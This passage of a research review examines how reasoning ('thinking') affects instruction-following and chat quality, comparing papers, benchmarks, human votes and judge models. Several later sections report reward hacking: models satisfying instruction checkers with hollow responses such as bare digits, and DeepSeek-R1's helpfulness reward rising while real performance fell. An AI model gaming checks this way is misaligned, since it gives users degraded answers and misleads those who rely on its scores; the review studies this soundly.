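Their example of the third pattern is a request for a magazine advertisement for a hotel booking service. The user bans commas and then adds, "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please repeat the exact entire request above." Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the request up to the ban on commas and wrote an advertisement without any. With thinking, it noted both rules but repeated the whole request, including the last sentence, which contains the only comma in its response. The researchers conclude that thinking distracted the model from a simple rule, but the model could equally have misjudged how much of the request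 to repeat.

The patterns also overlap. Thinking made models worse at repeating a request exactly, yet in another of the paper's examples it led the model to repeat a request that it had skipped when it didn't think first. The patterns describe particular responses but are little help in predicting the next one.

In a later study, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), the effect of thinking differed between two model families. The study tested five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models with thinking mode on and off, and removed the thinking text before scoring. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models. For the Hunyuan models, it rose by up to 3.3 points or stayed the same.

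These small changes conceal larger ones in both directions. Thinking changed the result on 10% to 20% of prompts for the Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B, for example, it fixed 5.2% of them and broke 6.5%. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 kinds of instruction by how thinking affected them in Qwen3:

| Group | Examples | Change with thinking, Qwen3 | Change with thinking, Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 kinds) | Total word count, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
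| Exact form (9 kinds) | No commas, all lowercase, a set closing phrase | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other (11 kinds) | Keywords, number of bullet points | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Hunyuan column is a fair test of the division, and all four models followed the same pattern. The Qwen3 column can't confirm the division, because the Qwen3 results determined the groups. The division also makes sense because a model can use a trace to plan how to reach 400 words, but it can plan to avoid commas and still type one 200 words later.

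Some of the exact-form loss comes from longer responses, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of responses of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out at least 42% of the pairs, including those where thinking changed the length most.

### Does the model stop attending to the instruction?

Li and colleagues suspected that thinking draws a model's attention away from the user's instructions. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated an instruction, then measured the average weight on those words:

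$$\text{constraint attention at step } t=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of marked tokens, $|C|$ is its size, and $a_j^{(t)}$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model writes its $t$-th token, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. The researchers compared the average for the final answer with and without thinking, in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Thinking lowered the average in most cases, and lowered it more when it led the model to break an instruction than when it helped.

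This is weak evidence that lost attention causes the failures. A trace adds hundreds of tokens while the total attention weight stays fixed, so the average weight on the prompt would tend to fall even if the model still used every instruction. A model may also copy an instruction into its trace and attend to the copy, which the measure doesn't count. The researchers also did not change the attention to test whether the model then followed the instructions.

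Qi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for another kind of failure. They took problems that a model had solved and added instructions that its correct solution already met, such as requirements on length or method. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 then got 3% of the mathematics problems wrong, along with 15% of questions that required combining several facts. In seven models tested on mathematics, attention to the added instructions was higher in wrong solutions than in right ones. The two results can both be true, because Qi and colleagues used a different formula and counted wrong answers instead of broken instructions. But if failure can occur with either too little or too much attention, attention scores alone can't explain it.

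Senthil Kumar ran a more direct test. When the model followed an instruction in one mode but not the other, Kumar copied part of its internal state from the successful run into the failed one, at the point where the model had read the prompt but written nothing, and had it answer again. For 52% of the exact-form failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one such swap fixed the answer. This suggests that many failures begin before the model starts thinking.

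A simpler explanation may be that the repairs were ordinary variation between attempts. The prompts for Qwen3's two modes normally differ only in the empty thinking block at the end. If that was the case here, the model's state before the block would be identical in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. That would fit the finding that the choice of layer or component to copy made little difference.

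### Instructions during mathematical reasoning

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built MathIF to test how well models follow instructions when solving math problems, since math is the subject that reasoning models train on most. Its 420 problems range from grade-school questions to recent competition problems. Each comes with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, using no capital letters or finishing with a set phrase.

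On MathIF, the best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.71% of the problems. Some much larger models did worse, including Qwen3-32B at 43.81% and R1-Distill-Llama-70B at 41.43%. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are not a guide to current assistants. The scores also can't show that reasoning models follow instructions less reliably than ordinary chat models, because the researchers did not test any ordinary chat models.

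Fu and colleagues found that models were less likely to both solve a problem and follow its instructions than to do only one. They take this as evidence that models sacrifice one for the other, but the same pattern can appear without any conflict between the two. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36% of the problems and followed all the instructions on 22%. If these were unrelated, it would do both on 8% of the problems, only solve the problem on 28% and only follow the instructions on 14%.

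The instructions' effect on correctness is better evidence. Adding the instructions lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 60% to 36%, and 20 other models also solved fewer problems. The loss was much smaller for some models trained with reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 73% to 70%.

To test how training affects instruction following, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on mathematics. For SFT, they used about 18,000 traces from QwQ-32B. In one version of reinforcement learning, they added a small reward for using the markers that separate the trace from the answer. Each cell gives the share of MathIF problems on which the model followed every instruction, then its average score on mathematics benchmarks.

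| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.9 / 12.5 | 7.6 / 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.5 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 11.0 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 24.8 |

SFT halved how often the larger model followed instructions, and other researchers also found that IFEval scores fell after SFT on mathematics. Most of the other declines are small. A drop of 2 points is about eight problems, and the two models not shown, which had specialised in mathematics before the experiment, lost no more than about 2 points. The format reward recovered most of what Qwen2.5-7B had lost in reinforcement learning, so part of that loss may have come from the model mixing its reasoning into its answer.

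### Do longer traces make it worse?

Fu and colleagues propose that a long reasoning trace increases the distance between the instruction and the final answer, which makes the model more likely to overlook the instruction. Three models they examined followed instructions less often when their traces were longer. But the difficulty of the problems could again explain both the longer traces and the missed instructions, since models also followed instructions less often on harder problems.

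Two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B directly changed the length of its output. The first prolonged the model's thinking by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop. On grade-school problems, the share of instructions it followed fell steadily as "Wait" was added more often. The second trained the model further with reinforcement learning, under different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all the instructions on 19.1% of problems and averaged 28.7 on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8. The difference in instruction-following is 20 problems, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

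If distance between the instruction and the answer is the cause, repeating the instruction just before the answer should help. Doing so raised Qwen3-32B's instruction adherence from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain could also come from emphasis, which repetition adds wherever it appears. Researchers could test this by repeating the instruction at the start of the trace and comparing the results.

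The length of the reasoning seems to matter less outside mathematics. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and its effect on instruction-following. Senthil Kumar found only weak relationships, and longer traces were associated with slightly more success on exact-form instructions. The distance between the instruction and the answer might still matter once a trace runs to thousands of tokens, which is more common in mathematics than in everyday requests.

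### Choosing when to think

Li and colleagues tested four remedies for the harm from step-by-step prompting:

- Show the model a few corrected examples in the prompt.
- Have the model check its response against the instructions and revise it.
- Ask the model whether thinking would help with this request, and let it think only if it answers yes.
- Train a separate classifier to make that decision.

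The examples often lowered scores, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 77.3 to 44.5. Models that chose for themselves when to think did so too often. The researchers recommend the classifier, which they trained on half of the prompts to predict which requests a particular model would answer better with thinking. On the other half, almost every model scored higher with the classifier than when it thought every time.

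But developers could simply leave thinking off, which scored higher than using the classifier for 10 of the 13 models in the paper's IFEval table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 75.2 without thinking, 69.7 with the classifier and 59.0 when it always thought. On ComplexBench, the classifier's scores were mostly within a point of those without thinking. The comparison is approximate because the classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts, but it gives little reason to use a classifier for requests like these.

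Checking and revising did better on IFEval, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3, both above their scores without thinking. But it requires a second response, and it made the smallest chat models worse. On ComplexBench, it lowered most models' scores.

Researchers are still studying when models should think. *HRBench* (2026) compares several methods for models with a built-in thinking mode, including judging a request's difficulty beforehand and switching to more thinking partway through a response if the model seems uncertain. Another approach is to keep the thinking but steer it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes inserting guidance about the user's instructions into the reasoning trace, which consistently improved IFEval scores.

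### Is the trade-off inherent?

Models can be trained to reason and to follow instructions at the same time, so better reasoning does not necessarily make them worse at following instructions. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics, science and requests that carried up to five instructions. A program checked the instructions that had a definite test, and a small reward model judged the rest, such as imitating an author's style. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, while its average on six reasoning benchmarks stayed at 52.0. Among those benchmarks, it lost 1 to 3 points on competition mathematics and gained on logic. A newer distilled model with 8 billion parameters rose from 79.7 to 87.1 on IFEval.

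Reasoning models may already be able to follow simple instructions before reinforcement learning trains them to do so. *VerIF* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's success rate on IFEval was over 20% higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one, so reinforcement learning has successful responses to reinforce.

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved instruction following without further training of this kind. It took an instruct model's parameter changes from its base model and added them to a reasoning model built on the same base. It first removed the part of those changes that would affect the markers around the reasoning trace, because a model that fails to close its trace can run its thinking into its answer. The merged model kept its reasoning ability.

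Training can also teach a model to obey instructions about the trace itself. In 2025, the open models tested in *ReasonIF* followed such instructions, for example to think in a particular language, in fewer than 25% of their traces. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-32B's rate on the same benchmark from 13% to 97%, though the rate was only 34% for kinds of instruction it had not trained on. Their method finds the first place where a trace breaks the instruction, replaces a token or two and lets the model continue from there. It then trains the model only on those replacements. The model's score on olympiad problems fell slightly, from 61% to 59%. Training Qwen3-32B with SFT on complete traces from a GPT model instead raised its rate to 92% but lowered its olympiad score to 43%.

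Recent tests are also more favourable to thinking than the 2025 results. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with thinking off and on, using three benchmarks that cover more than simple formatting. The table adds the IFEval scores from Senthil Kumar. Each cell gives the score with thinking off, then on.

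| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.5 / 59.0 | 73.0 / 70.6 |
| AdvancedIF | 18.1 / 23.9 | 30.9 / 41.1 |
| FollowBench | 53.8 / 58.7 | 64.7 / 67.7 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | 53.6 / 60.1 | 63.5 / 67.4 |
| ComplexBench, format | 50.7 / 51.5 | 55.6 / 57.7 |

Thinking lowered scores only on IFEval. It raised them on ComplexBench, where step-by-step prompting had lowered every model's score in 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Qwen3 models had been trained to think before answering and most of the earlier models had not. Training may also explain why models trained to think about chat did better on IFBench than matched models that answered directly in five of six pairs. The effect may still vary between models. In a test of only 57 prompts, *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 forgot instructions slightly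 more often than their non-thinking counterparts, but this did not necessarily hold for other models.

A response can follow an instruction exactly and still be poor. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that called for an explanation, with an added instruction to include exactly five numbers. It replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4, and IFBench's checker gave it full marks. Three judge models rated this response 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's response without the added instruction. Among leading models, those that followed IFBench's instructions most often tended to give worse responses.

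Training on such checkers makes the problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues used them as the only reward, small models' average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but the quality of their responses fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The researchers then added a bonus for responses that the original model would have been reasonably likely to give to the same request without the extra instructions. They gave no reward to responses that were too likely, because models could otherwise get the bonus by repeating themselves. With this reward, the IFBench score rose only to 34.6, but quality was 4.6.

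## Do people prefer the answers of reasoning models, and do automated scores agree with them?

Nearly all the chat scores so far come from judge models rather than people. In the few studies that asked people directly, participants tended to prefer reasoning models for hard or technical requests. Their preferences were weaker for everyday conversation and fiction, and varied from model to model. Judge models' scores sometimes show a much larger advantage than people's ratings do, and sometimes favour the model people liked less.

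### Small blind comparisons

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and compared it with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, human trainers who saw anonymous responses from both models preferred o1-preview's by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o's responses for personal writing.

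Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small but fairer comparison between their two Llama-3.1-8B models, which had the same training except that one thinks before it responds. They took 50 random prompts from WildBench, added responses from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and ranked the three responses to each prompt without knowing which model wrote which. They ranked the thinking model's response above that of the other 8B model on 62% of the prompts.

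The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 48% to 74%, so the true preference could be strong or absent. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 62% would have required about 135 prompts. The result is consistent with the thinking model's higher scores on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2, but it is too weak to confirm them.

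Results for fiction were more divided. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair had the same premise, and the readers chose which they preferred overall and which was better on each of five qualities. The last column shows an automated judge's choices.

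| Reasoning model and its opponent | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs where the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic thinking, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4 to 77.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5, high thinking, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7 to 80.8 | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4 to 57.5 | 19 of 20 |

Reasoning models received 55.2% of the votes overall, but all three intervals include 50%. The DeepSeek pair is the better test of reasoning training because its two models share a base model, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. Readers leaned towards the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. GPT-5 produced about 1.5 times as much reasoning at the high setting as at the automatic one, and its share of the votes was 2.9 points higher, but the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

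The reasoning models look slightly better on individual qualities. About 69% of these readers' votes on empathy went to GPT-5, although many users had complained that it sounded colder than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's stories won 61.4% of the votes for provoking emotion but only 39.3% for being engaging. Five of the study's 18 intervals exclude 50%, where chance alone would produce about one, and all five favour the reasoning model.

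Any two readers chose the same story overall 51.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random choices. One reader preferred the reasoning model in 36.7% of the pairs and another in 80%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to taste, because most readers' overall choices closely followed at least one of the qualities they had rated. With only seven readers, a different group could easily have reversed the result.

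### Votes from large numbers of users

Arena collects far more votes and lists many models both with and without thinking. The table shows 11 of these pairs. The everyday chat ranks come from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in January 2026, before the site changed its name to Arena. The creative writing ranks come from Arena on 22 November 2026. Each cell gives the rank without thinking, then with it, and a lower number is better.

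| Model | Everyday chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87 / 73 | 157 / 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72 / 60 | 141 / 120 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46 / 30 | 95 / 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14 / 12 | 63 / 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 / 9 | 37 / 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 4 | 33 / 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41 / 42 | 140 / 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 44 / 43 | 107 / 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 31 / 32 | 102 / 134 |
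| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 / 35 | 117 / 132 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 / 2 | 80 / 85 |

The thinking version ranks higher in nine of the 11 pairs for everyday chat and in six of the 11 for creative writing. The advantage is most consistent for Anthropic's Claude models. Thinking hardly affects the everyday chat ranks of DeepSeek's models, and their thinking versions usually rank lower in creative writing. In that category, DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks 27 places higher with thinking, but its update, Terminus, ranks 40 places lower with it, so single pairs are not very reliable.

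In the Qwen and Olmo pairs, the ordinary version did better than the reasoning version in everyday chat. The developers trained the reasoning versions separately, so the gap may come from that training and not from reasoning itself. Even in these pairs, the order can depend on the request, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B ranks 12 places above the ordinary version in creative writing.

The ratings behind the ranks are often very close. In creative writing, Claude Opus 4.7 is rated 1,489 at its high thinking setting and 1,482 with no setting listed. A 7-point gap means the higher-rated version wins about 51% of direct comparisons. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which republishes the site's ratings, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,502 with thinking and 1,501 without, each with a margin of error of 6 points.

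Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) comes to a less favourable result for thinking. Scale AI, a data company, runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two anonymous responses in the middle of a conversation and asks which they prefer. Only 12.4% of the prompts are about coding and 4.0% are reasoning tasks. These are the ratings of three Claude models after adjustments for style:

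| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,094 | 1,067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,075 | 1,033 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,066 | 1,039 |

On the usual rating scale, these gaps mean the version without thinking would win 54% to 56% of direct comparisons. When Scale AI sorted the comparisons by difficulty, the thinking versions did better on the hardest prompts, but it found little difference on the easier ones that make up most of the traffic.

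### Adjusting votes for style

The adjustments matter a great deal here. Scale AI estimates a strength $\beta$ for each model and adds terms for how the two responses look:

$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\sigma\big(\beta_1-\beta_2+\gamma^{\top}\phi\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\phi$ lists the differences in style between the two responses, and $\gamma$ contains the weight that voters give to each difference. A model's adjusted rating comes from its $\beta$ alone. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, does the same but divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so a response of 300 words against one of 100 counts the same as 600 against 200.

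Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed a slow model was being thorough.

Before any adjustment, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place, the two versions of Claude Opus 4 tied for sixth, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fifth without thinking and seventh with it. Most of the disadvantage of thinking therefore appears only after the adjustments. Adjusting for loading time is debatable because thinking makes these versions slow. If thinking improves a response, the regression may attribute part of that improvement to the delay. But adjusting for length alone also puts all three thinking versions below their counterparts, so the loading-time adjustment can't fully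 explain their lower ranks.

Arena also adjusted for style when it compared general prompts with the hardest ones from experts. Reasoning models as a group did relatively better on the expert prompts, but Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Without thinking, its rating was 85 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, but with thinking the difference was only about 52 points.

### Where judge models and people disagree

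Rankings from the better chat benchmarks broadly match human votes when the models differ a lot in quality, but matching them is much harder when two models are similar. The human rankings from Bhaskar and colleagues allow a rough check of automated scores, because a judge model also scored all three models on WildBench.

| Comparison | Difference in WildBench score | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
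| Thinking 8B over direct 8B | +4.9 | 62% |
| Thinking 8B over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | +21.8 | 60% |
| Direct 8B over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | +16.9 | 40% |

The judge scored the direct 8B model well above the 70B model, but human readers preferred the 70B model on 60% of the prompts. On WildBench, the thinking model's lead over the 70B model was more than four times its lead over the direct 8B model, yet its win rates against the two were about the same. The human sample is small, and the interval around the direct model's 40% win rate against the 70B model runs from about 28% to 54%. Still, the human results don't support the large lead the judge gave the direct model.

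The level of detail may explain part of the difference. The 70B model wrote very short responses. When a user asked for places to visit, for example, it gave a plain list with six to eight words per item. This brevity lowered its ratings overall, but the readers preferred the short responses for some requests, including mathematics problems. A judge that usually scores detailed responses higher would miss those exceptions.

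Automated scores and readers disagreed much more over fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* scored each quality of a story with the language model that had best matched human ratings of that quality on an older set of stories. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average won. The reasoning model's story won in 59 of the 60 pairs, including 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs, although readers leaned towards the non-reasoning model in the DeepSeek pairs.

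Comparing 98.3% of the judge's choices with 55.2% of the readers' votes somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the judge gives one verdict per pair and even a tiny difference in score decides it. The scores differed by only 0.41 points on average, and by 0.21 in the DeepSeek pairs. If each of seven readers had a 60% chance of choosing GPT-5's story, a majority would choose it in about 71% of pairs. But this exaggeration can't explain why the judge agreed with the readers' overall preference in only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs.

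The judge had seemed reliable beforehand because its scores on the older stories had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings. Those stories were written by people and by language models from 2023, some of them weak, so they varied widely in quality. A judge can learn to tell bad stories from good ones without learning which of two competent stories people will prefer.

The judge seemed to reward short sentences. Stories with shorter sentences received higher scores on most qualities, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so something else must explain why the judge gave R1 higher scores. Most of the judging models were older than the reasoning models, so they probably hadn't learned to favour the reasoning models' writing by training on it.

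### Does a second judge solve the problem?

Yin and colleagues usually used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. To check whether the advantage of chat training depended on that choice, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge the responses of three of their models. Each cell gives the score from Qwen2, then from Gemini.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 / 8.9 | 64.2 / 32.8 |
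| Multi-domain, verifier | 35.1 / 11.4 | 65.9 / 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 / 21.9 | 79.4 / 40.5 |

Both judges ranked the chat-trained model first, and its lead under Gemini is much larger than the margin of error of about 2 points. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Qwen2.

The judges' scores differ on almost everything else. With Qwen2 as the judge, a chat-trained model with 4 billion parameters beats the GPT-4 responses on both benchmarks, but with Gemini it loses on both, by almost four to one on AlpacaEval 2. Its lead over the mathematics model on Arena-Hard falls from 15.2 points with Qwen2 to 7.7 with Gemini. The size of the measured advantage of one kind of training over another therefore depends on the judge.

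Gemini did not rescore the base model, so the estimate that mathematics training produces 45% as much gain on AlpacaEval 2 as chat training still depends only on Qwen2's scores. The finding that prompts matter more than the choice of reward also depends only on those scores.

### How a reward model and a judge can share a bias

Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose a response has some quality $q$ that people care about, and some feature $s$ that merely resembles quality, such as a confident tone. The reward model $r$ used in training and the judge $J$ used in testing might then give it these scores:

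$$r=q+a\,s,\qquad J=q+c\,s$$

If $a$ is positive, reinforcement learning can raise the reward by making responses more confident without making them better. If $c$ is also positive, the judge scores the more confident responses higher, and the benchmark score rises by $\Delta q+c\,\Delta s$, where $\Delta$ is the change during training. A verifier doesn't reward $s$, so a model trained with one gains less from the $c\,\Delta s$ term.

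Even if $\Delta q$ were zero, a second judge with a smaller $c$ would give the chat-trained model a smaller lead but could still produce the same ranking. The results from Gemini fit this pattern, but they would also fit a real improvement that Gemini rates as smaller. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that reward models and judges encode the preferences in their training data, and that training a model against them can amplify social biases.

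With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the chat-trained model scores 77.0 on Arena-Hard and the mathematics model scores 62.8. The gap is still 14.2 points, so length and formatting explain only about 1 point of the original gap. Style control can't adjust for features that it doesn't measure, such as self-praise and offers to continue, both of which became more common when Bhaskar's twin models were trained with a reward model.

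The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to ask human readers, which Yin and colleagues did not do. A blind comparison of their mathematics-trained and chat-trained models on a few hundred everyday requests would show whether people see the same difference as the judges. Because the fiction readers disagreed with each other, such a test would probably also need many more than seven people.

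### Asking before answering

Someone who asks for a week's dinner plan may forget to mention that a family member won't eat fish. A good assistant might ask what the family doesn't eat, but on a single-request benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2, a question would probably lose to a complete plan.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to ask such questions in the middle of its reasoning. They first found the sentences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces where the model was least certain of its next words. GPT-4o-mini inserted a question to the user at those points, along with a plausible reply. They then trained the small model on these examples with SFT.

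Next came GRPO with a simulated user, a language model that knew what the user really wanted. The researchers' reward is equivalent to

$$R=S\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left[1+\mathbf{1}\{\text{asked}\}\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,H\right]$$

where $S$ is a fixed score, $n$ is the number of questions, $N$ is the maximum allowed, and $H$ is a judge model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. With a maximum of five, one question earns the full bonus, three earn half of it and five earn none. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the questions.

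The researchers tested the model on vague requests, with the simulated user replying. They scored document editing with BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference document.

| Version | Mathematics, % correct | Programming, % passed | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 15.2 | 9.1 | 34.92 |
| SFT, simulated user replies | 9.7 | 9.1 | 24.75 |
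| SFT and GRPO, model writes the replies itself | 20.8 | 10.9 | 41.05 |
| SFT and GRPO, simulated user replies | 32.7 | 22.9 | 41.36 |

SFT taught the model to ask questions but lowered two of its three scores. GRPO then raised all three well above the original model's, and the model asked between one and two questions per task on average. The replies to its questions were important in mathematics and programming, where they supplied missing information. They added almost nothing in document editing, so the gain there must come from another effect of the training. The trained model also used 1,700 tokens per mathematics task, compared with 3,610 for the original.

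Real users may be less patient than a simulated user, and the reward does little to discourage unnecessary questions. A correct answer after one question gets a higher reward than the same answer given directly, unless the judge model rates the question as useless.

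## How do developers combine reasoning and chat training in one model?

The controlled training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers' technical reports cover much larger models and longer training, and some give chat scores after each stage. But a stage usually changes the data, the rewards and the amount of training at once, and the reports don't include a matching model that skipped the stage. In the two most detailed reports, on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, chat scores rose during a final stage that rewarded good responses to general requests, and mathematics scores fell little or not at all.

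### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues give scores for the finished model and four earlier versions, all with 671 billion parameters:

1. R1-Zero is the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with a verifier.
2. Dev1 is the same base model after a warm start on a few thousand of R1-Zero's traces, rewritten to be easier to read.
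3. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
4. Dev3 is the base model again, after SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly solutions sampled from Dev2, and 200,000 general examples such as writing, translation and factual questions.
5. R1 is Dev3 after 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, the last 400 of which included general requests.

The last row of the table is DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base.

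| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 77.9 | 95.9 |
| Dev1 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 59.0 | 94.2 |
| Dev2 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 95.9 |
| Dev3 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 95.4 |
| R1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 39.2 | 90.2 |

Only two steps in the table show the effect of further training on an existing model, because Dev1 and Dev3 each restarted from the base model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, from Dev1 to Dev2, raised the AIME score by 15 points and AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7, but lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The final stage, from Dev3 to R1, raised AIME by only 1.7 points but AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 and Arena-Hard by 16.7. These results agree with the smaller experiments, in which mathematics training did little to improve models that could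 already chat.

Dev1 also scores 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.4 points higher on Arena-Hard. Much of that difference may come from presentation. R1-Zero gave only a final answer after its trace, and the judge model received only that answer. For Dev1's training examples, DeepSeek-V3 wrote readable solutions, and human annotators helped rewrite the traces in a conversational first-person style. Dev1 scores much lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which the researchers attribute to the small number of warm-start examples.

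Every version before the final stage scored below DeepSeek-V3 on both chat benchmarks. Even Dev3, which was trained on general examples partly taken from DeepSeek-V3's training data, was about 8 points behind on AlpacaEval 2 and 10 on Arena-Hard. After the final stage, R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on both, but still slightly lower on IFEval.

### What the final stage rewarded

The final stage added several rewards together:

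$$R = R_{\mathrm{reasoning}} + R_{\mathrm{general}} + R_{\mathrm{language}}$$

The first term comes from verifiers and applies to reasoning problems. The second comes mainly from reward models and applies to general requests, including creative writing, editing and role-play. The third is the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language. It was added because earlier versions tended to mix English and Chinese.

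In R1's final stage, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final response, as in the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues. This stage therefore partly trained the model to think before responding in chat, on a very large scale. But there was no otherwise identical model that answered directly, so we can't tell from R1 how much the thinking contributed.

The researchers used the preference rewards for only 400 steps because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. They don't report scores from just before those 400 steps, so some of the final gain could have come from the preceding 1,300 steps on reasoning problems. But the earlier reasoning stage had only a small effect, so those 1,300 steps probably don't explain most of the gain.

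Some of the gain may also reflect judge models' preferences. To train the helpfulness reward model, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare 66,000 pairs of responses using Arena-Hard's own judging instructions. Training R1 with that reward model probably helped it on Arena-Hard in particular, though the researchers reduced length bias by choosing pairs of similar length. Human voters also liked the finished model, which shared first place on Chatbot Arena with style control on a week after its release. There are no human votes for the earlier versions, so estimates of how much the model improved still rely on judge models.

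### Teaching Qwen3 to think or answer directly

DeepSeek offered R1 and its ordinary chat model separately. For Qwen3, released in 2025, Alibaba instead wanted one model that could do both jobs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Yang, Li and colleagues, describes four stages of training for the two largest models:

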